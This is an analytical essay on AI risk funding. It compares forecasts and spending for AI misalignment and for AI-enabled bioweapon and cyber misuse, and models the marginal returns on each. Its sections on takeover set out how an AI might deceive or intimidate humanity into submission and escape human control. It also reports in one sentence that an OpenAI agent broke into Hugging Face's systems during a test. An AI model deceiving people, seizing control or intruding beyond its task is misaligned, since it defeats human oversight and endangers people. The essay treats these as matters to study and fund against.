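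The five-year figures may also be too high. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk are probably more worried than their peers, and Saeri and colleagues note that their experts had no record as forecasters. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a different panel about a less deadly event, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert thought this 62% likely by 2050 but gave it no more than a one-in-four chance by 2031. The Delphi experts gave nearly a one-in-four chance to a million deaths or $100 billion in losses from weapons and cyberattacks alone, although their definition also included intangible harms.

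### From catastrophe to extinction

The best-known attempt to forecast catastrophe and extinction separately is the institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were specialists and "superforecasters", people who had done unusually well in earlier forecasting contests on politics and economics. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity (about 800 million people today) within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000.

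Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute, gives the medians for AI. Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* gives the medians for pathogens. The last column divides the second probability by the first.

| Cause and forecasters | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 | Extinction as a share of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
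| AI, specialists | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| Engineered pathogens, superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% | about 1% |
| Engineered pathogens, specialists | 3% | 1% | 33% |

Dividing one group median by another gives only a crude estimate of *q*, but it's about the best the tournament offers. On the superforecasters' numbers, a catastrophe caused by AI is around fourteen times as likely to end in extinction as one caused by an engineered pathogen. The biology specialists' numbers show no such gap, and imply that a pathogen that killed a tenth of humanity would have a one-in-three chance of killing nearly everybody.

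That one-in-three figure would greatly affect a budget, but it comes from only seven people. Fourteen biology specialists, many of them graduate students, entered the tournament, and half did not complete the final survey. Nobody wrote down reasons for these forecasts, because the organisers feared that discussing how to kill everyone with a pathogen would produce dangerous ideas.

The same shares leave out every permanent loss in which most people survive. If AI systems took over and kept humanity comfortable, the event would count as neither a catastrophe nor an extinction. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord used the broader category of existential catastrophe and put the risk over the following century at about 10% for misaligned AI and 3.3% for engineered pandemics.

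The institute's 2026 panel made newer AI forecasts using the same threshold, a tenth of humanity. If AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and AI remains a capable assistant, the median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid, and AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work by 2030, the figures rise to 1%, 5% and 10%, and the median expert attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI. The rapid-progress figures are more relevant for anyone who expects superintelligence within a few years.

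These forecasts combine misuse with misalignment. Both an AI-designed plague released by terrorists and a massacre by a rogue AI would count. Some panelists thought AI was becoming so involved in every other danger that a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine.

For biological misuse alone, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports estimates from 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity. The median specialist put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if an AI model could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, though most participants had expected it to take until after 2030. If the yearly risk stayed at 1.5%, the chance of at least one such epidemic in ten years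 would be about 14%. But an epidemic of that size is a tiny fraction of the size of the one in the tournament's question, and the world could recover from most of them.

### How much the forecasts are worth

Forecasters who study the same arguments about AI still disagree enormously about the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in which 22 people with opposing views tried to find out why. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. The project defined existential catastrophe narrowly, as extinction or a collapse that left the world economy or population tiny for at least a million years. This definition excluded a rich world permanently ruled by AI systems.

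Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the tournament had also barely changed either side's views, despite four months of discussion and prizes for good arguments.

Forecasters' track records have not settled the disagreement so far, though 38 of the tournament's 172 questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and superforecasters had given only a 2.3% chance, and specialists 8.6%, of that happening so early. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, and people who did better on the short-term questions were no more or less worried about extinction than people who did worse.

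That lack of correlation is a reason not to dismiss the superforecasters, but it doesn't make their numbers for AI reliable. Those numbers partly reflect an expectation of slow progress. When the organisers told superforecasters to assume that human-level or transformative AI would arrive by 2070, their estimate of extinction risk more than quadrupled, from 0.225% to 1%. The 2022 medians are best treated as a record of what people thought before ChatGPT. Even at that time, Hadshar reports, both groups gave AI the largest share when asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among the risks to humanity's survival.

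### Whether an attack could kill everyone

The forecasts give a probability of extinction without explaining how it would happen. In May 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which examines the practical difficulties of killing everyone. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician tried to disprove their own hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They considered only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to.

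The team first considered nuclear war and found no plausible way for AI to use it to cause human extinction. Even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, the explosions would not reach everyone, because people are too numerous and scattered. The fires would produce less ash than the asteroid impact that ended the dinosaurs, and the fallout would not cover all usable farmland.

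A pathogen was more worrying. One that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks the species could eventually recover from a few thousand survivors. A combination of pathogens might kill nearly everyone it infected. But remote communities would cut themselves off as soon as they understood what was happening, and the attacker would then have to hunt them down. The team could not rule out extinction by this route or say whether it was likely.

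The third scenario used gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons, less than the mass of plastic the world makes in a year, would make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The team accepted this as an extinction threat. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), they were less clear about what AI would contribute, and whoever made the gas would have to hide a very large chemical industry.

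The team concluded that to cause human extinction in any of the three cases, an AI would need to have that as its objective, control the relevant physical systems, persuade or deceive people for long enough, and keep running after its human maintainers had died.

The study is about an AI attacker, but people using narrow AI would face most of the same obstacles. A death cult could supply the objective itself, and software might help it design the pathogen. The last stage would be much harder, because the cult's members would be exposed to their own plague, and their computers would stop working soon after the power stations lost their staff, when someone would still have to find the islanders. On this question RAND's analysis seems a better guide than the guesses of seven specialists, and it fits the superforecasters' ratio of about 1% much better than the specialists' 33%. However, RAND's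 team warned that an attacker could combine methods, for instance by following a less lethal plague with nuclear strikes on the surviving towns.

In its rebuttal, *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory argues that a superintelligence need not choose one of the three methods RAND's team thought of. Its main objection is that conquerors seldom kill everyone. In 1940 the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, or roughly one in every 8,000 inhabitants. The Observatory argues that an AI could similarly frighten or deceive humanity into submission, then cause extinction later by any method and at any speed it chose. It also doubts that an AI would have to wait for capable robots to spread a pathogen, as RAND's team assumed, because the AI could hire people.

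One commenter replied that this criticism unfairly changed the question, because RAND had deliberately considered only techniques for killing everyone. The commenter said a critic who thought the list was too short should have added a concrete example. But the commenter agreed with the Observatory about robots, and thought existing drones could probably spread a disease.

Both sides have a point, because they are discussing different catastrophes. People who release a plague do not gain control of the survivors, so for misuse, the difficulty of killing the last few communities lowers *q*. That difficulty hardly matters for a takeover, because the loss can be permanent without any attempt to kill everyone, and a study of lethality would not measure that loss.

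### Recovery from collapse

If an attack leaves survivors, whether the damage is permanent depends on what they and their descendants can do. In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction*, Rodriguez (2020) examined whether the collapse of civilisation would kill the survivors of the original disaster. Rodriguez was fairly optimistic in a later interview, summarised by Wiblin and Harris (2021) in *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*, because catastrophes affect some regions much more than others, so some populations would probably escape the worst, and as few as 300 survivors might be enough to restore the human population.

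This is less strange than it sounds, because a population of 300 that grew by 1% a year would reach 8 billion in about 1,700 years. That is a dreadfully long time for the people living through it, but very short compared with the billion years for which the Earth may stay habitable.

A large population would not guarantee that civilisation recovers. Britain industrialised with coal that lay close to the surface, and much of the world's easily reached coal and oil has been used. Survivors would have some advantages over the first industrialists, though. Cities would contain vast amounts of refined steel and copper, some hydroelectric dams would still work, and a single surviving library would save centuries of rediscovery. Plagues and cyberattacks leave most buildings and machines standing, so they are probably easier to recover from than a nuclear war that kills the same number of people.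 Rodriguez's 2020 analysis left aside the chance that technology would stagnate indefinitely or that people would rebuild into a dystopia they could not escape.

A second disaster could also strike during the recovery. RAND's team thought the risk of extinction could stay high even when enough people had survived to rebuild, because a small population would be far more vulnerable to the next catastrophe, including a natural one.

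### War, tyranny and accumulated damage

A misuse catastrophe could also do permanent harm through governments' responses to it. If an engineered disease appeared in one nuclear power and its leaders blamed another, the result might be a war that did more damage than the disease. Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke describe uncontrolled global war as one of the oldest and most persistent visions of total disaster in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*. AI gives such a war some new causes. RAND's team considered the possibilities that a government might give AI a formal role in nuclear decisions, that false information might convince leaders they had to strike, and that an AI might gain control of nuclear systems without permission. The Observatory's rebuttal points out that RAND rejected these as routes to extinction only because it thought a single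 nuclear winter would leave survivors.

A government might also keep its emergency powers for good after an attack. The institute's 2026 panel estimated a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progressed rapidly. But "authoritarian" there refers to a score on a published index of democracy, and many countries have moved in both directions on it. The value of *q* depends on whether AI would make such a regime unusually hard to remove. Saeri and colleagues cite one reason it might. Rulers have always needed other people to work, fight and obey, but if machines can do the work and the policing, strikes and mutinies lose much of their force.

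The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two kinds of existential risk from AI. In a "decisive" catastrophe, one overwhelming event, such as a takeover, ends human control. An "accumulative" catastrophe is a series of events, none of which has to look existential when it happens. Many smaller harms, such as cyberattacks, mass manipulation and economic disruption, gradually weaken the institutions that people rely on to recover, until a shock that a healthy society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

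If that is right, *q* depends on the state of the world as well as on the disaster. For example, if a first pandemic has a 1% chance of proving permanent, and a second one that arrives before the world has recovered has a 10% chance, the chance that at least one proves permanent is 1 − (0.99 × 0.90), or nearly 11%. Treating both as if they struck a healthy world would give only about 2%. These numbers are invented, and an early disaster could instead reduce later risks. Some members of the institute's panel expected an early AI disaster to frighten governments into protective rules before anything larger happened. Similarly, an outbreak that leaves behind better vaccines and disease monitoring lowers the *q* of the next one. Nobody has good evidence about which effect would be stronger.

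The indirect routes probably account for most of the permanent risk from misuse. Someone might, for example, give a plague that killed three billion people a 0.1% chance of leading directly to extinction, a 1% chance of leaving a civilisation that never recovered, and a 3% chance of producing a worldwide tyranny that never ended. That gives a *q* of about 4%, nearly all of it from outcomes that the tournament's extinction question did not cover. Someone who thinks tyrannies always fall in the end could reasonably put *q* ten times lower, but either figure is more defensible than zero.

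### Whether anyone could undo a takeover

Most writers who worry about misaligned superintelligence assume that *q* for a takeover is close to one. This is partly true by definition, because takeover means that AI systems gain *lasting* control. The argument is that an AI in power would lack the weaknesses that have ended human regimes. It need not grow old, quarrel over succession or depend on soldiers who might change sides, and it could keep copies of itself in many places. If it were also far better at planning than its opponents, it could presumably foresee and prevent a revolt.

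A gradual loss of control might be just as hard to reverse as a sudden one. A survey respondent quoted in Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* also makes Chin's distinction between the two. The respondent, who worked on the 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment*, thinks that without a change of course, humanity may be more likely than not to lose all its power and go extinct, whether suddenly or gradually. In the gradual version, people hand over one job and one decision after another, and resistance may never seem necessary.

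But the Observatory's example of Rotterdam also shows that a defeat can be reversed. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 and was free again in 1945 because other countries were still fighting. An AI system might likewise take control of one company, one army or one country and then lose it. RAND's fourth requirement also matters here, because AI systems that need people to run power stations and replace broken chips cannot dispose of those people, who could refuse to cooperate if they realised what was happening. Early losses of control may therefore be partial and correctable, especially if the systems involved are not much more capable than their opponents. Forecasters should not give every serious loss of control the *q* of a complete takeover, though that *q* may still be high. If three in ten serious losses of control became permanent, the *q* of a serious loss of control would be 30%.

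Other dissenters accept that the loss of control might last but doubt that it would destroy nearly everything of value. AI systems might spare humanity because they cared slightly about people, or because killing everyone would take more effort than it was worth. The takeover would still be permanent, but a world in which people lived well on one planet while machines used the rest of the galaxy would be much better for people and their descendants than extinction.

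The machines might also have lives that matter in themselves. MacAskill and Assadi's point about an AI civilisation continuing the human one implies that the future could still be valuable if humans lost control of it. Whether it would be depends on whether such systems could be conscious and whether they would want anything worth having. Misaligned goals are any goals that nobody intended. They cover a very wide range, and there is no particular reason to expect most of them to be good.

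A funder can allow for these doubts by replacing *qF* in the earlier formula with *qsF*, where *s* is the share of the future's value that the catastrophe destroys. If *q* and *s* are both 0.9, the expected loss from a takeover is 81% of the future's value. If *s* is only 0.5, because the machines preserve or create much that matters, the expected loss is 45%. For the plague with a *q* of 4%, it is at most 4%. Doubts about *s* therefore roughly halve the gap between the two catastrophes, from around twenty times to eleven. Raising the plague's *q* from 0.4% to 4% reduces the gap tenfold, so it is more valuable to find out whether disasters that look recoverable would be permanent than to find out *s*.

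### The published estimates

No estimate in the table below measures takeover alone, and the extinction figures leave out most of the ways misuse could do permanent harm. Where two figures appear together without a label, the lower one comes from superforecasters and the higher one from specialists.

| Source | Date of forecasts | What it measured | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 2020 | Existential catastrophe within about a century | Misaligned AI 10%; engineered pandemics 3.3% |
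| Hadshar | 2022 | AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 2.13% and 12% |
| Hadshar | 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% and 3% |
| Williams | 2022 | Engineered pathogen kills a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 0.8% and 3% |
| Williams | 2022 | Engineered pathogen causes extinction by 2100 | 0.01% and 1% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Published 2024 | AI causes extinction or unrecoverable collapse by 2100 | Sceptics 0.12%; worried group 20% |
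| Forecasting Research Institute | Published 2025 | Human-caused epidemic kills over 100,000, yearly risk | 0.3%; 1.5% if AI matches top virologists |
| Saeri and colleagues | September–November 2025 | Over a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or similar harm by 2030, under business as usual | Weapons and cyberattacks 21%; misalignment about 17% |
| Saeri and colleagues | September–November 2025 | The same harm, with pragmatic mitigations | Weapons and cyberattacks 12%; misalignment 9% |
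| Forecasting Research Institute | May–June 2026 | AI-related catastrophe kills a tenth of humanity by 2100 | Slow progress 2%; rapid progress 10% |

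## What is spent on each risk now

Nobody keeps a single set of accounts for the two risks. Philanthropists publish the most detail, while governments mostly report budgets for much broader programmes, and AI companies reveal very little about what alignment costs them. Some of the published sums are grants already paid, while others are pledges, forecasts or discounts on a company's own products.

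### Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, gives more to AI safety than any other philanthropic funder. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. Donors gave AI safety about $9 million in total in 2017, according to 80,000 Hours' career guide *Grantmaking for AI safety*. In 2025 Coefficient alone gave more than $400 million.

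*AI safety funder bulletin*, a hand-compiled digest of grantmakers, explains in a footnote that this figure is the sum of two Coefficient funds' published grants, so it excludes any unpublished ones. It also covers much more than alignment. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) puts technical AI safety, the part closest to alignment, at $157 million in 2025, up from $46 million a year earlier. Other AI grants pay for governance research, training programmes and other work that may be relevant to misuse, misalignment or both.

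Coefficient's AI giving in 2026 will probably be more than twice as large. The March letter warned that giving might not rise dramatically, because staff might spend their time helping to found new organisations instead of expanding existing ones. Two months later, Coefficient's AI teams wrote in a recruitment post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, that they expected about $1 billion of AI grants from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation alone.

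Staff are the main limit on this spending, according to the same post. One new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year that would otherwise usually sit in an account for another year. A commenter doubted this and named five organisations that could each use another $10 million. A Coefficient grantmaker replied that some groups want to depend less on one funder, and that others could do useful work with more money, but not useful enough to meet Coefficient's standard. Coefficient has since launched *Project Tailwind*, a call for people to start ambitious AI safety initiatives. Its spending on AI is therefore a poor guide to how much it thinks the problem deserves.

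Biosecurity receives far less. The letter gives no annual total for it, but in May 2024 Open Philanthropy's programme page showed more than $200 million of grants since the programme began. A copy of the successor page that Longterm Wiki saved in March 2026 shows more than $260 million. That is an increase of about $60 million in 22 months, or roughly $33 million a year. Both totals are rounded and either page may have been out of date, so the true rate could easily be half or twice that. Coefficient's AI grants in 2025 were about six times as large as even the doubled rate.

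The biosecurity team's priorities are protective equipment such as reusable respirators, buildings that keep germs out, detectors that work on any pathogen, and fast development of drugs and vaccines. All four would also help against a natural pandemic. The letter says Coefficient still has to make some budget decisions in which giving more to one fund means giving less to another, so the gap between its AI and biosecurity spending is partly a choice.

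### The OpenAI Foundation

Much of the OpenAI Foundation's money goes to neither risk. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, Taylor promised at least $1 billion in total over the following year for disease research, jobs, AI resilience and community programmes. The first disease grants totalled $100 million. In September, *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets.

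Zaremba put the grants of the OpenAI Foundation's AI resilience programme at more than $130 million. The Foundation has not published how the money is split among the programme's four areas, but an equal split would give each about $33 million. On 1 October the Foundation's home page still linked to Zaremba's statement as the latest on the programme.

Zaremba explains what the programme will favour within each area. In biology, it prefers defences that work against any pathogen. In cyber defence, it will help organisations that can't afford to protect themselves, since large companies can. In model safety, it wants independent institutions to test AI systems, because the developers already spend heavily on their own research. Cyber defence was added later, as Taylor's list of areas for early work had only the other three.

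The Foundation has also committed $25 billion over an unspecified number of years, to be split between AI resilience and disease research.

### Other donors and the $40 billion

The funders in the bulletin gave more than $540 million to AI safety in 2025 and expect to give about $1.8 billion in 2026. Many of the entries are guesses. For example, the $350 million for Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, comes from doubling its growth in the first half of the year. Some grants appear twice because one funder passed money to another.

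The "AI safety" totals include work on problems other than misalignment. Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit that plans to give $100 million in 2026, lists preventing AI misuse among its priorities. The bulletin also includes $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation, an estimate based partly on the $130 million of resilience grants, which include biosecurity and work on young people.

Far more money may follow. In an interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, spoke of "$40-ish billion" a year of new giving. That figure came from a model by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who estimated that share listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion of charitable assets. Donors who spent a tenth of that each year would give $37 billion. 80,000 Hours reports the estimate's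 range as $37–100 billion.

The money would go to all kinds of causes, including malaria and museums. If 5% of the $40 billion went to AI safety, that would be $2 billion a year, slightly more than all the bulletin's funders together expect to give in 2026. Berger was also describing a projection, not a commitment, as Stan (2026) points out in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*.

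The first of the two listings took place on 19 November 2026, when Anthropic's shares began trading. Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026) describes it as the largest public offering ever, and CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the company raised $81.3 billion. That money belongs to Anthropic, so any new philanthropy will come from the founders' and employees' own shares. Dina's *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (2026) reports that staff could sell only 10% of theirs on the first day. Berger told Smith that Coefficient had "basically no idea" how much it might receive, because Anthropic's donors will each decide for themselves.

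The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, so a lower company valuation leaves it with less to give. OpenAI has not gone public. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that it wouldn't rush to do so (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). In November its president, Greg Brockman, said he expected it to be ready for an IPO in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). Investors had shown less interest than OpenAI hoped, and it had cut the valuation it was seeking from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes (2026, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*).

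### Companies

OpenAI's $1 billion for cyber defence is the largest published company commitment against misuse. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* describes the sum as subsidised access to its Daybreak security models and products, training, technical support and partnerships. *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes it as AI credits. The Straits Times reports that the first recipients are American water utilities, electricity grid operators, state and local governments, community banks and non-profits.

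Like the credits promised to the British biosecurity laboratory, these are worth less to the recipients than cash. They probably also cost OpenAI less than a billion dollars. If running the models costs 30 cents per dollar of list price (an invented figure), OpenAI would spend about $300 million. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to be generous, because a utility that builds its defences around Daybreak may later pay for it. Separately, OpenAI offers verified government bodies its main cyber-defence access at half the standard price, which could be either a donation or ordinary marketing.

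Companies may well spend more on alignment than philanthropists give in total, but no reliable figure exists for company spending. Zaremba writes only that the companies invest "substantial resources" in model safety. Coefficient Giving, which competes with them for staff, reports that people working on safety at the big companies could earn millions of dollars a year. Using invented but not absurd figures, 500 such people at an average of $2 million a year each would make staff costs alone $1 billion a year, excluding computing power.

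Even a company that wanted to publish its alignment budget would have trouble deciding what to include. Training a model to follow instructions, for example, makes it less likely to do something nobody wanted and also easier to sell.

How much computing power goes to each risk is just as unclear. In the best-known promise, OpenAI said in July 2023 that over four years it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence. It disbanded the team responsible in May 2024, and Fortune reported that the team had never received that share. This is a reason to treat other commitments, including the billion promised for cyber-defence, as upper limits until somebody reports what was delivered.

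### Governments

Britain's AI Security Institute works on both risks. When the government renamed it from the AI Safety Institute in February 2025, ministers said it would concentrate on dangers with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime. But its research agenda also includes alignment and controlling AI systems that may be untrustworthy, so the £120 million it was promised in October 2026 can't be counted entirely as spending on either risk. The clearest British figure for spending on misalignment is still the Alignment Project's £27 million.

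The American counterpart has had much less money and leans further towards misuse. Congress allowed it up to $10 million in the 2024 fiscal year. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and directed it to assess foreign AI systems and "demonstrable" risks, naming cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Staffing may also limit what both institutes can do. Berger told Smith that government AI institutes have had difficulty keeping people.

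Public biodefence budgets are much bigger. Britain's Biological Security Strategy of 2023 put existing government spending at about £1.5 billion a year, including work on animal and plant diseases. In the 2024 fiscal year the US Congress provided about $2.8 billion for three programmes that develop, buy and store medicines and vaccines for emergencies. Those programmes also prepare for natural outbreaks and for chemical and nuclear attacks. All three began before 2010, so they were not created in response to the risk of chatbots helping terrorists.

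### How the boundary changes the ratio

Whether the world spends more on misuse or misalignment depends almost entirely on what counts as misuse spending. The table starts with the narrowest definition and adds to it row by row. The last column compares each total with the $1.8 billion that the bulletin's funders expect to give to AI safety in 2026. The table omits company spending on alignment because nobody knows it, and the figures come from different years, so only large differences mean much.

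| Counted as misuse spending | Rough total | For each dollar of AI safety giving |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient's biosecurity grants | $0.03 billion | 2 cents |
| Plus OpenAI's cyber-defence commitment at face value and the £100 million for Britain's AI biosecurity laboratory | $1.2 billion | 65 cents |
| Plus the British and American public biodefence budgets above | $6 billion | $3.30 |
| Plus all spending on information security | $219 billion | $120 |

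The last row uses a 2025 forecast by Gartner, a market research firm, that organisations worldwide would spend about $213 billion on information security that year. Most of that money protects companies from ordinary theft, fraud and extortion.

The second row is the closest to spending aimed at AI-enabled attacks, but its ratio is also the least stable. If OpenAI's credits cost it 30 cents on the dollar, misuse spending falls from 65 cents to about 26 cents for every dollar spent on misalignment. The ratio could also be higher, because AI safety giving includes an unknown amount of work on misuse. If a third of that $1.8 billion belongs on the misuse side, misuse receives about $1.47 for every dollar that goes to misalignment.

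Some projects address both risks. Coefficient's biosecurity work is concerned with AI systems themselves as well as human attackers. OpenAI's cyber programme is meant to protect essential services from AI-enabled attacks, and patching a server is as useful against an AI agent acting as the attacker as it is against a criminal. OpenAI had learned in July that its own software could be the attacker, when one of its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test.

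A funder who wants to know how neglected each risk is should count all the spending that reduces it, whatever the label or motive. A stockpiled smallpox vaccine protects people equally well whether or not the attacker had help from AI, so much of the public biodefence money belongs in the total. Most of the $213 billion does not belong there, because a bank's fraud filters do little to keep a power grid running.

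## How much risk extra effort removes

Neglectedness is one of three factors that funders multiply to estimate a marginal return. EA Forum's *ITN framework* credits the method to Holden Karnofsky, who developed it around 2013 at the organisation that became Coefficient Giving. In late 2014 the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt gave it a quantitative form, which 80,000 Hours published. Each factor is a ratio:

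importance = good done / share of the problem solved

tractability = share of the problem solved / proportional increase in resources

neglectedness = proportional increase in resources / extra dollars

Multiplying the three factors cancels the middle terms and leaves the good done per extra dollar, or the marginal return. Completely solving the problem of a possible catastrophe means reducing its probability to zero, so the good done equals the expected loss from that catastrophe.

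The invented figures for the $10 million grant fit this scheme. The expected loss was 100 units from takeover and 5 from the pandemic. Suppose also that alignment research already receives $1 billion a year and screening $100 million.

| Factor | Alignment research | DNA screening |
|---|---|---|
| Importance: harm prevented by solving 1% of the problem | 1 unit | 0.05 units |
| Tractability: share solved by a 1% increase in resources | 0.01% | 0.04% |
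| Neglectedness: increase in resources from $10 million | 1% | 10% |
| Harm prevented by $10 million | 0.01 units | 0.02 units |

Takeover is twenty times as important, but screening is four times as tractable and ten times as neglected, so extra effort on screening prevents twice as much harm.

Neglectedness adds nothing if the funder already knows what $10 million will achieve. If screening received $1 billion a year instead of $100 million and the grant still removed the same risk, neglectedness would be ten times lower and tractability ten times higher, so their product would be the same. Neglectedness is useful only to someone who has to guess tractability, perhaps from similar problems, and then uses current spending to turn that guess into a return per dollar. *Against neglectedness* argues that effective altruists, who try to find the most effective ways of doing good, value neglectedness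 highly with little justification, and that even a brief look at a field would be better evidence. Relying on neglectedness is especially worrying for misuse, where spending ranges from 2 cents to more than $3 for each dollar of AI safety giving, depending on what is counted.

### Why returns usually fall

Suppose a problem will cost between $10 million and $100 billion to solve, and the cost seems equally likely to fall in each of the four tenfold ranges between those figures. Each tenfold increase in total spending across that span then raises the chance of having solved the problem by 25 percentage points. An extra $10 million adds about one point if the field has already spent $100 million, but only about a tenth of a point if it has spent $1 billion.

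This is the reasoning behind a common assumption that benefits rise with the logarithm of resources. Cotton-Barratt argued that expected benefits from work on a problem of unknown difficulty should often follow roughly this pattern:

*B* = *a* log *R* + *c*

Here *B* is the expected benefit, *R* is the resources invested, and *a* and *c* are constants. The benefit of one more dollar is proportional to 1/*R*, so an extra dollar does a tenth as much good in a field with ten times the resources.

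Returns also fall because funders tend to choose the best projects first. *Publication Outcome of Public Funding in Science* gives some evidence from highly successful researchers at a leading American institution. Among them, a 1% increase in total funding went with 0.33% more papers and 0.11% lower quality. If those rates held, doubling a researcher's funding would produce about 26% more papers, with average quality about 7% lower. With ten times the funding, an extra dollar would produce about a fifth as many extra papers as before, whereas the logarithmic rule predicts a tenth. However, the number of papers is a poor measure of how much risk the research removes.

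Some spending has increasing returns. In a simple model, if each person who catches a new disease infects three others, about 94% of the population eventually catches it. Respirators that cut new infections per case from three to 1.5 lower that share to about 58%. Cleaner air that halves new infections per case again, to 0.75, prevents a large epidemic. The second halving protects more people than the first because it brings new infections per case below one, so the outbreak shrinks.

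The same can be true of a problem that researchers must solve completely. If an AI system is safe only when they solve five separate problems, and they have a 50% chance of solving each, they have about a 3% chance of solving all five. Guaranteeing a solution to one of them raises this to about 6%. If the other four were already solved, guaranteeing a solution to the last would raise it from 50% to 100%. A funder who stops halfway may therefore achieve very little.

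This does not necessarily refute the logarithmic rule, because Cotton-Barratt's reasoning can start from a problem that yields no benefit until somebody solves it. The expected benefit still rises smoothly with spending, because nobody knows how much money a solution will take. The rule fails if a funder knows more about the cost, for example that no solution could cost less than $50 billion. Another $10 million for a field that has spent $1 billion would then be useless unless other funders also contributed. The rule can also fail when there is a deadline, because more money doesn't make a two-year experiment finish in six months.

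### Where each defence interrupts an attack

Someone planning a biological attack has to learn what to do, obtain the materials, make the pathogen and release it, and the pathogen then has to spread. A cyberattacker needs a way into a computer system. The main defences against misuse interrupt these plans at different steps.

| Measure | What it interrupts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on AI models | Getting instructions or technical help | Other models may lack them |
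| DNA screening | Buying genetic material | Some suppliers don't screen |
| Early detection | Unnoticed spread of a disease | Somebody has to respond |
| Respirators and cleaner air | Infection | They have to be in place in time |
| Patching software | Breaking into a computer system | Owners may be slow to install the patch |

GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* describes five kinds of model safeguard. Developers can remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse harmful requests, monitor its use and restrict who has access. They also test models before release, which helps developers decide how strict the other four safeguards should be but doesn't stop an attacker by itself.

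Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by an AI security company, measures how often such safeguards fail. Attempts to get help with biological weapons succeed 2.9% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If each attempt were independent, someone who kept trying against Astra would have an even chance of succeeding by the 24th attempt. A developer that notices the third attempt and closes the account greatly reduces that chance, so refusals and monitoring are more effective together. Someone who succeeds in getting a harmful answer is still far from having a weapon.

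Early detection gives people more time to respond to an attack, though it doesn't prevent one. If the number of infections doubles every four days, an outbreak noticed 12 days sooner will have infected an eighth as many people. That can make the difference between isolating a few hundred people and closing a country, but only if the health ministry acts on the warning.

Respirators and cleaner air can work against an airborne disease that nobody has seen before. But Scharfman and Strahle (2026), in *Biosecurity Strategy*, point out that defensive equipment doesn't improve as fast as software. A better model can reach millions of users in a day, while a factory may need months to make enough respirators for a city.

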